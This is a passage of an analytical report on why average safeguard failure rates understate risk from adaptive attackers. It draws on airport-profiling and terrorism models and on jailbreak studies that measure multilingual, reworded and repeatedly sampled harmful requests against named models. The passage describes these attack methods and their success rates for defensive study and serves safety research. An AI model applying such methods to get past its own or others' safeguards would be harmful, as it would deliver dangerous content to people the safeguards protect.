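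Clymer and colleagues use a simpler version of the idea for AI systems. For each tester, they plot the time spent evading safeguards against the number of harmful requests fulfilled, grading each answer from 0 to 1 by how helpful it is compared with an unrestricted model's. This makes time the common unit, but the problem of predicting what attackers will do remains. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)* likewise concludes that testers can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

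### Expected cost per success

Money is another common unit. In Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, the security firm puts forward a proposal of its own, to report this figure alongside success rates:

expected cost per success = total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs

The average cost of a success equals the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. Irregular calculated this for a state-of-the-art model from around the time of GPT-5.2, which it tested on cyberattack challenges. On one challenge, the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or about $224 per success. On another, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or about $965 per success. Almost all of that money was spent on failed runs. The successful runs themselves cost only $2.87 and $7.15 on average, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failed run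 can continue up to the limit.

These rates measure what a model can do rather than how often its safeguards fail, but the same division works for both. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved if the cost is manageable even at a low success rate. That is reasonable when attackers can retry freely, but Irregular accepts that it doesn't hold when a failed attempt alerts the target or closes off the route. It also accepts that test environments often lack the defences of live systems.

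If a model never succeeds, the formula gives no result, and Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluators spent before they stopped. If the runs are independent and there are enough of them, spending T without a success implies, with 95% confidence, that the average cost per success is at least about T/3. This is a useful assurance if T is $10,000, but not if it is $100.

The figure also goes out of date when prices fall or attackers improve their tools. Wei reports in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that about $36 of computing raised an agent's success rate on one set of hacking exercises by more than 40% over its baseline. As with the search for C, an attacker pays this cost once and spreads it over every later success.

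For the example system, the cost of accounts belongs in the total. Suppose that a try costs one cent and d is 2%.

| | New account costs $5 | New account costs $200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First success, including the search | $440 | $16,000 |
| Each later success | $2.10 | $76 |
| Average over 100 successes | $6.50 | $236 |

The tries themselves account for only $40 of the search. Nearly everything else depends on how easily an excluded attacker can come back.

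### When searching isn't worth it

An attacker who expects one success from a finding has an effective rate of 0.025%, which is still 3.6 times the average failure rate. This advantage shrinks as the list of plausible groups grows. At about 726 groups, the ratio of C's failure rate to the average, searching at random works no better than imitating ordinary users. The average is then a fair guide to the risk from an attacker who can't reuse the finding.

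*Where Do All the Attacks Go? (2011)* uses a similar argument to explain why most internet users seem to escape harm each year despite their many weaknesses. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth. Large-scale attacks have to be profitable on average, so one easy victim isn't enough. Attackers who put work into each victim need to pick rich ones. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, this requires wealth to be both visible and concentrated in a few people.

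An attacker must discover the dog's name afresh for every victim, but a weak group found once in a widely used AI model can be exploited on every copy. Even so, attackers may be slow to look for one. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, argue that the large fixed cost of developing an attack leads mass attackers to use only one weakness per software version, to prefer easy ones, and to delay taking up new ones. They test their model on two million attack signatures. If attackers of AI systems behave the same way, a known weak group could go unused for some time while an older method still works, and blocking that method would give them a reason to switch.

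The time and money needed to find the weak group can therefore keep the risk near the average as long as each finding yields few successes, or successes are worth little to the people who might search. Fast patching and expensive accounts both help. If the weakness persists and the finding spreads, the search only delays the rise to the worst-group rate, by about 40 days for one attacker with 100 tries a day. Patching also comes too late to stop someone who needs just one success and values it at more than the cost of the search, which is $440 with $5 accounts.

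## Modelling studies of terrorism risk and airport screening

In the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001, security analysts in the United States argued about how far airports and governments should rely on estimates of who or what is most dangerous. Airports can't search every passenger thoroughly and governments can't protect every target equally, so both have to set priorities, and attackers can then adapt to them.

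### Learning who gets searched

In 1999 the US aviation regulator deployed the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS). It gave each passenger a threat score by comparing what the authorities knew about them with a secret profile of known terrorists. Staff gave extra attention to the highest scorers on each flight and to a few people picked at random. In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued that any such system is less secure than searching the same number of people at random.

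Their reason is that passengers can tell whether they have had the extra search. A terrorist group can send its members on ordinary flights with nothing illegal in their bags, see which ones avoid the extra search, and choose one of those for the attack. The title refers to a fairground stall where anyone can step up and see whether they are a winner.

In their model, every passenger gets at least a basic search, which catches an armed terrorist 25% of the time. A thorough search catches one 75% of the time. Chakrabarti and Strauss chose both figures arbitrarily. The airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. If it picks them all at random,

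chance of arrest = 0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 29%

Under CAPS, the airport picks 2% at random and 6% by profile. If c is the chance that the profile flags the attacker,

chance of arrest = 0.02 × 0.75 + c × 0.75 + (0.98 − c) × 0.25 = 26% + c/2

Profiling therefore beats random search only if c is above 6%. If a group finds a member whom the profile never flags, c is zero and the chance of arrest is 26%. The paper calls this four percentage points worse than random search, but its own figures give a difference of three. In the selection formula, such a group has put all its weight on the member most likely to get through.

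No group can be certain that the profile will never flag a given member, so Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated how many trial flights a group would need to defeat it. Because the real scores were secret, they assumed bell-shaped distributions, with terrorists averaging 50 out of 100 and other passengers 30 in some runs, and 70 and 20 in others. They simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of distribution and number of trial flights. CAPS became worse than random search once the group required about four unflagged trial flights before attacking. At six, the score was useless for identifying the attacker. A more accurate profile made little difference to these results.

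The loss is small, though, compared with what the profile gains against attackers who don't make trial flights. If the profile flags half of them, the airport arrests 51%, compared with 29% under random search. On these figures, profiling catches more attackers overall as long as more than 12% of them don't make trial flights. That undermines the claim that profiling must be less secure. But profiling doesn't help much against the most dangerous groups, who may be the ones that prepare. Chakrabarti and Strauss cite a press report that the September 11 hijackers had practised on the flights they later attacked.

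They recommended improving the basic search. Increasing its detection rate from 25% to 40% raises the chance of arrest under random selection from 29% to 42.8%, because 92% of passengers get no other search.

### When probing puts attackers off

In *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, Martonosi and Barnett (2006) replied that supporters of profiling talked about identifying terrorists but rarely asked whether the search would then find the weapon, and that critics had ignored deterrence.

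Their model has five parameters. C is the chance that the profile classes a terrorist as high-risk, and r is the share of low-risk passengers whom staff pick at random for a thorough search. The basic search detects the weapon with probability p1 and the thorough search with probability p2. If the terrorist goes to the airport,

chance of success = (1 − C)(1 − r)(1 − p1) + (C + (1 − C)r)(1 − p2)

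The fifth parameter, T, is the lowest chance of success at which the group will go ahead. Chakrabarti and Strauss had implicitly assumed that T was low enough not to matter.

In the main example, a lone terrorist gets a thorough search, which works 85% of the time, if the profile flags him, and a basic search, which works 20% of the time, if it doesn't. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging him, there are no random selections, and T is 25%. Without a trial flight, his chance of success is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 41%, so he attacks. If he takes a trial flight first, he learns whether the profile flags him. If it does, his chance of success is 15% and he gives up. If it doesn't, his chance is 80% and he attacks. Probing therefore lowers the overall chance of a successful attack by nine percentage points, to 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%, because he gives up when flagged and some of those attacks would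 have worked.

This result depends heavily on T. The same formula, with the other numbers unchanged, gives the following.

| Lowest chance the terrorist will accept (T) | Success without a trial flight | Success with a trial flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 15% | 41% | 41% |
| 15% to 41% | 41% | 32% |
| 41% to 80% | 0% | 32% |
| Above 80% | 0% | 0% |

In the third row, a terrorist who would have stayed at home learns that the profile doesn't flag him. Later in the article, Martonosi and Barnett suppose that T is spread evenly between 25% and 75%. Trial flights in this example then raise the overall chance of a successful attack from 13% to 32%. Adding a second group member also reverses the result. If the profile flags the two independently, the chance that at least one gets through unflagged is 64%, and a group with a T of 25% then succeeds 51% of the time. Martonosi and Barnett doubt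 that groups have an endless supply of members, or that the authorities would fail to connect one member with another. Those doubts are fair, but probing reduces the danger only in a fairly narrow range of cases, and Martonosi and Barnett themselves say only that it sometimes happens.

Their point about the basic search is sturdier. If r is close to zero,

chance of stopping an attempted attack ≈ p1 + C × (p2 − p1)

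A one-point rise in the basic search's detection rate (p1) adds a full point to the chance of stopping an attack if the thorough search's detection rate (p2) rises equally, as is likely since the thorough search includes the basic one. A one-point rise in the profile's accuracy (C) adds only p2 − p1 of a point. The study's tentative guesses are 50% for C, 20% for p1 and 50% for p2, which give a 35% chance of stopping an attack. Raising that to 40% takes five more points of basic detection or nearly 17 more points of profile accuracy.

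Deterrence then magnifies the gain. If the checkpoint stops 35% of attempted attacks, 65% succeed, and if T is spread evenly between 25% and 75%, one group in five finds that too risky to try. The overall chance of a successful attack is 0.8 × 0.65 = 52%. If the checkpoint stops 40%, three groups in ten stay away and the overall chance falls to 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Stopping five percentage points more of the attempts therefore lowers the overall chance of a successful attack by ten points, although Martonosi and Barnett concede that a group deterred from attacking a plane may attack something else.

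Nobody knows the real parameters. One estimate had put C, the chance that the profile flags a terrorist, at 90 to 96%, but the profile flagged only six of the 19 hijackers on September 11. Three more got extra attention because of their travel documents. Security staff let all nine board, and the thorough search of the time didn't look for the box cutters they apparently used. Martonosi's doctoral thesis, *An Operations Research Approach to Aviation Security* (2005), had already reached the same two conclusions, that the underlying search matters more than the profile and that a loophole can occasionally lower the chance of a successful attack.

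### Profiles that attackers can game

Neither of these models lets the airport adjust its settings in response to attackers. Game theorists added this, along with the cost of searching innocent people. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Passenger Profiling for Transportation Security*, Cavusoglu, Koh and Raghunathan (2010) considered an airport that searches every flagged passenger by hand and sends the rest through a screening device. They compared its cost, detection of attackers, reliability of device alarms, and inconvenience to normal passengers with those of an airport that doesn't use profiling. Profiling is better on all four measures if and only if the profile is good enough relative to the device. If the device is very good, profiling can be worse on all four.

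The result changes if the airport keeps everyone in the automatic screening and uses two devices, one tuned for flagged passengers and one for the others. Profiling then makes alarms more reliable and reduces inconvenience even when the device is good. At least part of the trouble with CAPS may therefore have come from how the airport used the flags.

*Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security* (Cavusoglu, Kwark and colleagues, 2013) models attackers who can alter their behaviour and attributes to fool the profile. Even then, under the best profiling arrangement, total expected cost is no higher than without profiling, staff inspect normal passengers no more often, and they detect at least as many attackers. The benefit grows as the profile becomes harder to fool. The cost result is not very surprising, because an airport that can tune two devices freely can also tune them identically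 and ignore the profile.

This result differs from Chakrabarti and Strauss's because they fixed the share of thorough searches that went to flagged passengers at three quarters. An airport that knows how easily attackers can game its profile can give the profile less weight, but an airport that wrongly trusts its profile has no such guarantee. Persico and Todd also show, in *Passenger Profiling, Imperfect Screening, and Airport Security*, that targeting searches better does not necessarily lower the overall crime rate.

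### Dividing a budget between sites

The contrast between accidents and attacks is sharper when a government decides which places to protect than when an airport decides which people to search. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how to divide money among sites at risk from either chance or an adversary. They assumed that each unit of money reduces the damage at a site by a fixed amount. Under that assumption, the best policy against chance is to concentrate the money on the sites where it has the most effect, while the best policy against an adversary is to spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion.

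In a hypothetical example, a port would suffer $90 million of damage if hit, and a warehouse would suffer $60 million. Each $1 million spent on protection reduces the damage by $4 million at the port or $6 million at the warehouse, and the total budget is $10 million. A storm is equally likely to hit either site, while an attacker chooses the site where the damage would be greater.

| Spending on port and warehouse ($ million) | Damage if port is hit | Damage if warehouse is hit | Expected damage from a storm | Damage from an attacker |
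| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 10 | 90 | 0 | 45 | 90 |
| 6 and 4 (in proportion to damage) | 66 | 36 | 51 | 66 |
| 9 and 1 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 |

Each dollar prevents more damage at the warehouse, so the first row is best against storms. But an attacker could still do $90 million of damage, as much as if the government had spent nothing. The last row is best against an attacker because the most damage he could do is the same at both sites. Moving money from either site to the other would let him do more damage at the site that lost it. *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) extended the problem to several kinds of protection that work better at some sites than at others.

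Some terrorists choose targets carefully, while others strike for reasons that have little to do with how well the targets are defended, and a government may not know which kind it faces. In *Hybrid Defensive Resource Allocations in the Face of a Partially Strategic Attacker*, Shan and Zhuang (2013) modelled an attacker who might be strategic, responding to the defences, or non-strategic, attacking each target with a fixed probability. They calculated what the government loses by being wrong about the type, and found that planning for a strategic attacker is generally the better choice even when the chance of a non-strategic one is well above 50%.

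The port and the warehouse behave in the same way. Planning for an attacker when the threat is a storm adds $9 million in expected damage, while planning for a storm when the threat is an attacker adds $36 million. The government should therefore choose the last row if the chance of a strategic attacker is above 20% and the first row if it is below. No compromise between them is ever better than both. The 20% threshold comes from invented numbers, and changing the cost of either mistake alone would move it. The asymmetry is likely to be common, however, because an attacker looks for whatever the storm plan left exposed.

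### Can anyone estimate the probability of an attack?

In Shan and Zhuang's model, the government needs a probability for each type of attacker. The US Department of Homeland Security went further by asking experts how likely each kind of attack was. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended this approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. Their best-known critics are Brown and Cox (2011), who quote them at length in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*.

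Probabilistic risk assessment was developed for engineered systems such as nuclear reactors. Ezell and colleagues applied it to terrorism with the formula

risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × consequence if it does

They called the expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. In their view, every probability depends on what the person estimating it knows, so uncertainty about a terrorist is not fundamentally different from uncertainty about a pump. They argued that experts can compare how technically difficult different attacks would be and judge the relative probabilities from that. This argument has some merit, because a government that has to divide its money between threats is already guessing how likely they are, and it can examine those guesses if it writes them down.

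Brown and Cox objected that attackers act on their own knowledge, which may exceed the expert's. Publishing an estimate can also make it wrong. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who sees the ranking avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work. The two attacks ranked most likely then have a probability of zero. Another attacker might trust the experts and choose whichever attack they ranked first, in which case a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

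Their main example doesn't assume that the attacker can see the estimates. An attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at each. The standard analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B because it is more likely to work, and recommends protecting B heavily.

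Now suppose that the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. With probability 60% the answer is yes, and the attacker goes ahead with B. With probability 40% it is no, and the attacker tries A, which has a 30% chance. Compared with no protection,

protecting B heavily saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average

protecting both lightly saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives on average

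Although the expert's 60% was correct, the recommendation based on it still leads to the loss of 36,000 lives. Brown and Cox add that research matters only if it can change the attacker's choice. If research could show only that B's chance is 40% or 80% and A's is 25% or 35%, the attacker would always prefer B and the standard recommendation would be right.

They also consider an attacker who can find out whether each plan would work, and who prefers A if both would work. The expected deaths in all three cases follow from their figures.

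| What the attacker can find out | Chance of attacking A | Chance of attacking B | Chance of a successful attack | Deaths with B heavily protected | Deaths with both lightly protected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing that changes the choice | 0% | 100% | 60% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 72% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 30% | 42% | 72% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

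Brown and Cox say that the last case has the lowest risk for the defender, because it is the only one in which the attacker may not attack. They conclude that better information for attackers may reduce threats. The chance of an attack does fall, from 100% to 72%. But in this example every attack that the informed attacker gives up would have failed, and the chance of a successful attack is higher than when the attacker knew nothing. Information saved lives in Martonosi and Barnett's model because the terrorist was unwilling to risk a 15% chance and gave up some attacks that would have worked. An attacker without that reluctance is at least as dangerous when better informed.

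Since the defender may not know what research the attacker can do, Brown and Cox recommend listing the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender does know, and choosing the plan whose worst expected loss is smallest. Here that means protecting both targets lightly, which leads to at most 144,000 expected deaths. If the attacker can't learn anything useful, this plan leads to 60,000 more deaths than protecting B heavily. A defender who considered only the first two rows, and thought the second less than 62.5% likely, would expect fewer deaths from following the standard advice. Brown and Cox would answer that nobody can say how likely the second row is, which returns to the original disagreement.

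### Past success rates can point the wrong way

A second example from Brown and Cox uses invented records of 2,111 attacks instead of expert opinion. It is the closest parallel to the problem with average failure rates.

| | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
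| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both kinds of attacker, but its overall success rate is lower because nearly everyone who has tried it was an ordinary attacker. A defender who has only the bottom row will conclude that A is four times as likely to succeed as B, and will spend the money on stopping A. If the new defences push everyone towards B and the success rates in each group stay the same, the overall success rate will rise from 29% to 49%.

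The 11% is an accurate average for the people who chose B in the past, but the defender can learn very little from it about what would happen if other people chose B.

### The exchange that followed

Ezell and Collins answered in a letter to the journal, and Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), which quotes the letter's main objections. Ezell complained that the critics had repackaged limitations he and his colleagues had already identified, and had overlooked the obvious fact that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know when estimating attack probabilities. He also objected that nobody had shown the alternative methods would scale up from toy examples to real terrorism risk.

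Brown and Cox answered the first objection by saying that analysts can't take into account knowledge they don't have. An analyst who sees only the bottom row of the table above can't work out the other rows just by thinking about what attackers know. They defended their use of toy examples on the grounds that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

Both replies are logically correct. But a counterexample shows only that the formula can mislead, not how often or by how much, so Ezell's question about scale remained reasonable. The robust method also relies on experts, who must judge what attackers could know, though this is less demanding than assigning a number to each attack.

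The two sides also disagreed about how well experts predict. Brown and Cox had cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which found that expert probabilities for political and military events tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to a military forecasting programme with a target of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox responded with an evaluation of the programme, which found that naive models could come close to the target by using past values of what they were predicting. Such a model does well as long as nothing changes but misses every new conflict, so a high accuracy figure can be misleading when most cases are uneventful.

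Some researchers later tried to combine game theory and risk analysis. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes adversarial risk analysis as a hybrid of the two that does not assume common knowledge between attacker and defender.

### From airports to AI inputs

Airports and AI systems differ most in how much time, money and risk an attempt involves. A trial flight takes a day and the price of a ticket, and it shows the group only whether the profile flags one member. To find out whether the search would detect a weapon, the group has to risk an arrest. With an AI system, a test can also be the attack, because if the system fails, the attacker already has what they wanted. If it doesn't, they can usually try again in a few seconds.

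Deterrence is much weaker as a result. Martonosi and Barnett guessed that terrorists want at least a 25% chance of success. An attacker on an AI system will keep going as long as the chance of success multiplied by its value exceeds the cost of a try. In the search example, each try costs one cent and 2% of failures also lose the attacker a $5 account, so the average cost of a try is about 11 cents. Someone who values a success at $1,000 will therefore continue at any chance above about 1 in 9,000. If an account costs $200, the threshold rises to about 1 in 250. Developers can therefore raise T, but it is hard to see how they could get it near 25% without making the system very unpleasant for everyone else.

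Probing can't be relied on to discourage attackers of AI systems, because an attacker whose request fails can change the request. The lone terrorist, by contrast, gave up because the profile had flagged him and he couldn't change who he was.

The preference for baseline screening applies better to AI systems. If a developer applies its strongest safeguards only to accounts or topics that look suspicious, attackers have good reason to find out which ones don't. Stronger safeguards on every request leave attackers fewer weak spots to find. They will also be cheaper than thorough searches of every passenger if software does the checking, though mistaken refusals inconvenience ordinary users, much as airport queues do. A developer can hide that it has flagged an account more easily than an airport can hide a search, but users can see when a request is refused.

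The budget models apply only partly to AI systems, because Golany and colleagues start with a list of sites, whereas a developer has no complete list of groups.

Attackers of AI systems usually resemble Brown and Cox's informed attacker, because anyone with an account can do research on the system. But the developer can do the same research first, at about the same cost. It may also have better data than Ezell's analysts did, because attempts to misuse a popular system are far more frequent than terrorist attacks. Records of those attempts show what attackers do under the current safeguards but, like the 46% and the 11%, they can mislead a developer about what will happen after it blocks the most popular method.

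## Experiments on how failure rates differ between kinds of request

The attacker's advantage in the three-group example depends on the system failing 5,000 times as often on C as on A. Researchers have looked for such differences in real models by giving them the same harmful requests in several languages or wordings and counting the failures for each version.

### The same requests in ten languages

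Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, tested two OpenAI models, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Those models are now outdated, but the study's design separates accidental failures from deliberate attacks, and later researchers reused its requests. Most of the 315 requests came from an existing collection of conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. Native speakers translated each request from English into nine other languages. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese are "low-resource", meaning that each makes up less than 0.1% of a large collection of web pages from which most models learn. Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese are "high-resource", with more than 1% each, and Arabic, Korean and Thai fall in between.

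In Deng and colleagues' "unintentional" condition, the model received only the translated request. This represents people who write in their own language and get past the safeguards without trying to. In the "intentional" condition, the researchers added an English attack text of the kind that malicious users share online. GPT-4 read a machine translation of each answer and judged whether it was unsafe. The unsafe rates below are percentages, and the averages weight each language equally.

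| | ChatGPT, unintentional | GPT-4, unintentional | ChatGPT, intentional | GPT-4, intentional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.6 | 1.0 | 72.1 | 28.3 |
| Chinese | 2.2 | 3.5 | 81.3 | 41.9 |
| Italian | 2.9 | 2.5 | 83.2 | 44.4 |
| Vietnamese | 7.9 | 4.8 | 81.3 | 34.3 |
| Arabic | 6.0 | 3.5 | 82.5 | 29.8 |
| Korean | 9.8 | 3.8 | 80.0 | 34.9 |
| Thai | 18.1 | 5.1 | 81.9 | 46.7 |
| Bengali | 28.3 | 12.7 | 83.2 | 38.4 |
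| Swahili | 7.9 | 6.3 | 83.5 | 43.5 |
| Javanese | 8.6 | 11.4 | 71.4 | 52.4 |
| Average | 9.2 | 5.5 | 80.0 | 39.5 |
| Worst ÷ average | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.04 | 1.3 |

Without the attack text, ChatGPT failed on 89 of the 315 requests when they were in Bengali and 2 when they were in English. GPT-4 failed on 40 in Bengali and 3 in English. With the attack text, ChatGPT failed about four times in five in most languages, so an attacker who had that text gained almost nothing by also choosing the language.

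The unintentional condition only roughly imitates accidental failures, because most of the requests came from people who were trying to cause a failure, and few ordinary users would send them. The 28.3% figure applies at least as well to a naive attacker writing in Bengali as to a Bengali speaker who causes a failure by accident.

An attacker can also try one language after another. When Deng and colleagues counted a request as successful if any language produced an unsafe answer, the unintentional rate was 44.8% for ChatGPT and 27.3% for GPT-4, with at most one try per language. Both rates are well above those for Bengali alone, because the language with the most failures varied by topic. ChatGPT did unusually badly on weapons in Bengali and on drugs in Thai. If failures in different languages had been independent, ChatGPT's rate would have been about 63%, so many of the failures must have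 occurred on the same requests.

Deng and colleagues reduced the gap by training ChatGPT further on only 500 examples, made up of 50 in English and their translations. Its average unsafe rate in the nine other languages fell from 10.2% to 4.0% without the attack text, and from 80.9% to 60.0% with it. Increasing the proportion of refusals in the training examples made the model even safer but worse at ordinary tasks.

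### Has the gap narrowed?

On the requests used to test GPT-4 in 2023, the gap in unsafe answers between low-resource and high-resource languages has mostly closed for large commercial models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tried those requests on 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and collected 81,900 answers. The unsafe rate was 24.5% in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The low-resource rate was 1.1 times the high-resource rate, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4 in 2023. The overall rates aren't comparable between the two studies because the models and the grading differ, but rates above 20% show that models can still be unsafe when the gap is small.

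For nine of the 13 models, failure rates in the two groups of languages differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The rate was higher in low-resource languages by 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3, 9.4 for EXAONE 3.5-7.8B and 17.4 for Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Lee and colleagues write that all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had gaps within one point, but they report a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro.

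For some models, the gap between English and other languages has reversed. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million answers to the same requests from 16 models, mostly the smaller and cheaper versions that companies sell. They tested 61 configurations by varying the settings that control how random the answers are. In 22 of these, including every one from xAI's Grok family, the model failed most often in English. Grok's unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language, so its worst rate can be at most about 1.7 times its average. The researchers checked whether Grok was safer in other languages only because it hadn't understood the requests, but lack of understanding explained only about 2% of the answers. The reversal also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on a second, separately constructed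 set of requests.

An attacker who found that GPT-4 was weakest in Bengali would succeed less often against Grok in Bengali than in English. A weakness found in one developer's model may therefore be of little use against another's, which adds to the work of finding weaknesses.

Which language draws more harmful answers can depend on how the attacker phrases the request. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues compared English and Korean on 1,235 requests about weapons, terrorism, crime and military secrets. On a harm scale from 0 to 100, the answers of 14 models scored about ten points lower in Korean. But the requests used deceptive framing that experts had first written in English. When the researchers removed the framing and asked directly, the difference shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones, whose answers were more harmful in Korean.

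Other recent work finds that the earlier gap between languages persists, mainly in small models and in languages outside Deng's set. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English and 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in five other languages. Swahili and Bengali had the highest rate, 10.7%, or 1.4 times the average of 7.8% across all six languages. The sample is small, and zero failures in 75 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to 4%, but the difference between English and the other languages is too large to be chance.

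Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, tested 12 South Asian languages and found that the safety verdict for the same request agreed across languages in only 12.8% of cases. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines models' internal activity instead of their answers. For harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, most models showed less than 10% of the refusal signal that they showed in English. A weak refusal signal is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how often a model would comply.

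The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) concludes that models remain more vulnerable in such languages. Its most striking figures, attack success rates of 79% in low-resource languages and less than 15% in high-resource ones, are for GPT-4 and may not hold for later models. The gap seems to have largely closed in widely tested languages and on requests that have been public since 2023, where developers had reason to check for it.

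### Ten thousand answers to each request

All these comparisons average over many requests in each language. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the failure probability of individual requests. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next, but many safety tests grade only one answer per request.

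Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests in English, with no attack text, to five small models whose weights anyone can download. They first collected one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, and then 10,000 answers to each with the usual randomness. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
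| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one answer per request but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 answers per request. The 10,000-answer figures show the share of requests that fail at least once, so a request that fails once in 10,000 tries counts fully towards the 74.0% but adds almost nothing to the average failure rate.

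A model judged the answers, and with this many answers, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If it wrongly called one safe answer in 10,000 harmful, a request that never produced a harmful answer would still have a 63% chance of counting as a failure. The judge probably made fewer mistakes than that on Olmo's answers, because a uniform error rate above about one in 50,000 would by itself have pushed Olmo's result above 17.9%. But it may make more mistakes on other models' answers.

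Four of the five models date from 2024, and the fifth, Olmo 3, is more recent. None is close to the size of the leading commercial models, so the percentages are weak evidence about those models. The method probably applies to them too, as does the warning that checking only one answer per request can miss most of the requests that sometimes fail.

### Estimating a rare failure

Collecting 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, an old statistical method for measuring rare events. They make a less safe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity, take k answers from that version, and correct for the fact that it gives harmful answers too often:

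estimated failure probability = (1/k) × sum over the k answers of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge calls answer x harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives exactly that answer, and q(x) is the probability that the altered version gives it.

Suppose the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 tries, an altered version does so half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely from the altered version. Of 500 answers from the altered version, about 250 will be harmful. Counting each of these as 1/5,000 gives a total of 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000, which is the original model's rate. If the 500 answers came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

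The altered model has to stay fairly close to the original. If it mostly produces harmful answers that the original would hardly ever give, the corrections vary so much that the estimate becomes unreliable. Angell and colleagues limit this by blending the two models' word choices, or by switching to the original after the opening of an answer. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests. The method then needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to reach generally matching results.

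The method needs access to the model's weights, so only the developer can use it on a closed model. Angell and colleagues also tried it on leading but harmless questions that can cause a model to flatter the user or make up facts. It was at least as accurate as plain sampling with the same number of answers, so it can measure some accidental failures too.

### Small changes of wording

Because estimating each request's failure probability took little compute, Angell and colleagues could test many wordings. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests, which left 309. The rewordings kept the meaning and weren't designed as attacks, but they often changed the failure probability by several orders of magnitude.

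One request asked how to spread xenophobia. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated failure probability was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with the worst rewording. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 0.28, and for Phi-4 from about one in a million to 0.19. The low estimates are hard to check, since 10,000 plain samples are too few to distinguish one in eight million from zero. Plain sampling did confirm that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers quickly.

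Qwen's worst rewording is 2,250 times as likely to fail as the original, but at most 26 times as likely to fail as the average wording, if the 26 wordings are equally common. The worst one alone contributes 0.45/26 to the average failure probability, which must therefore be at least 1.7%. An attacker who doesn't know which wording is worst, and picks one of the 26 at random for each try, needs at most 58 tries on average for a first success, compared with about 5,000 using only the original and about two using only the worst.

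### From tested requests to new ones

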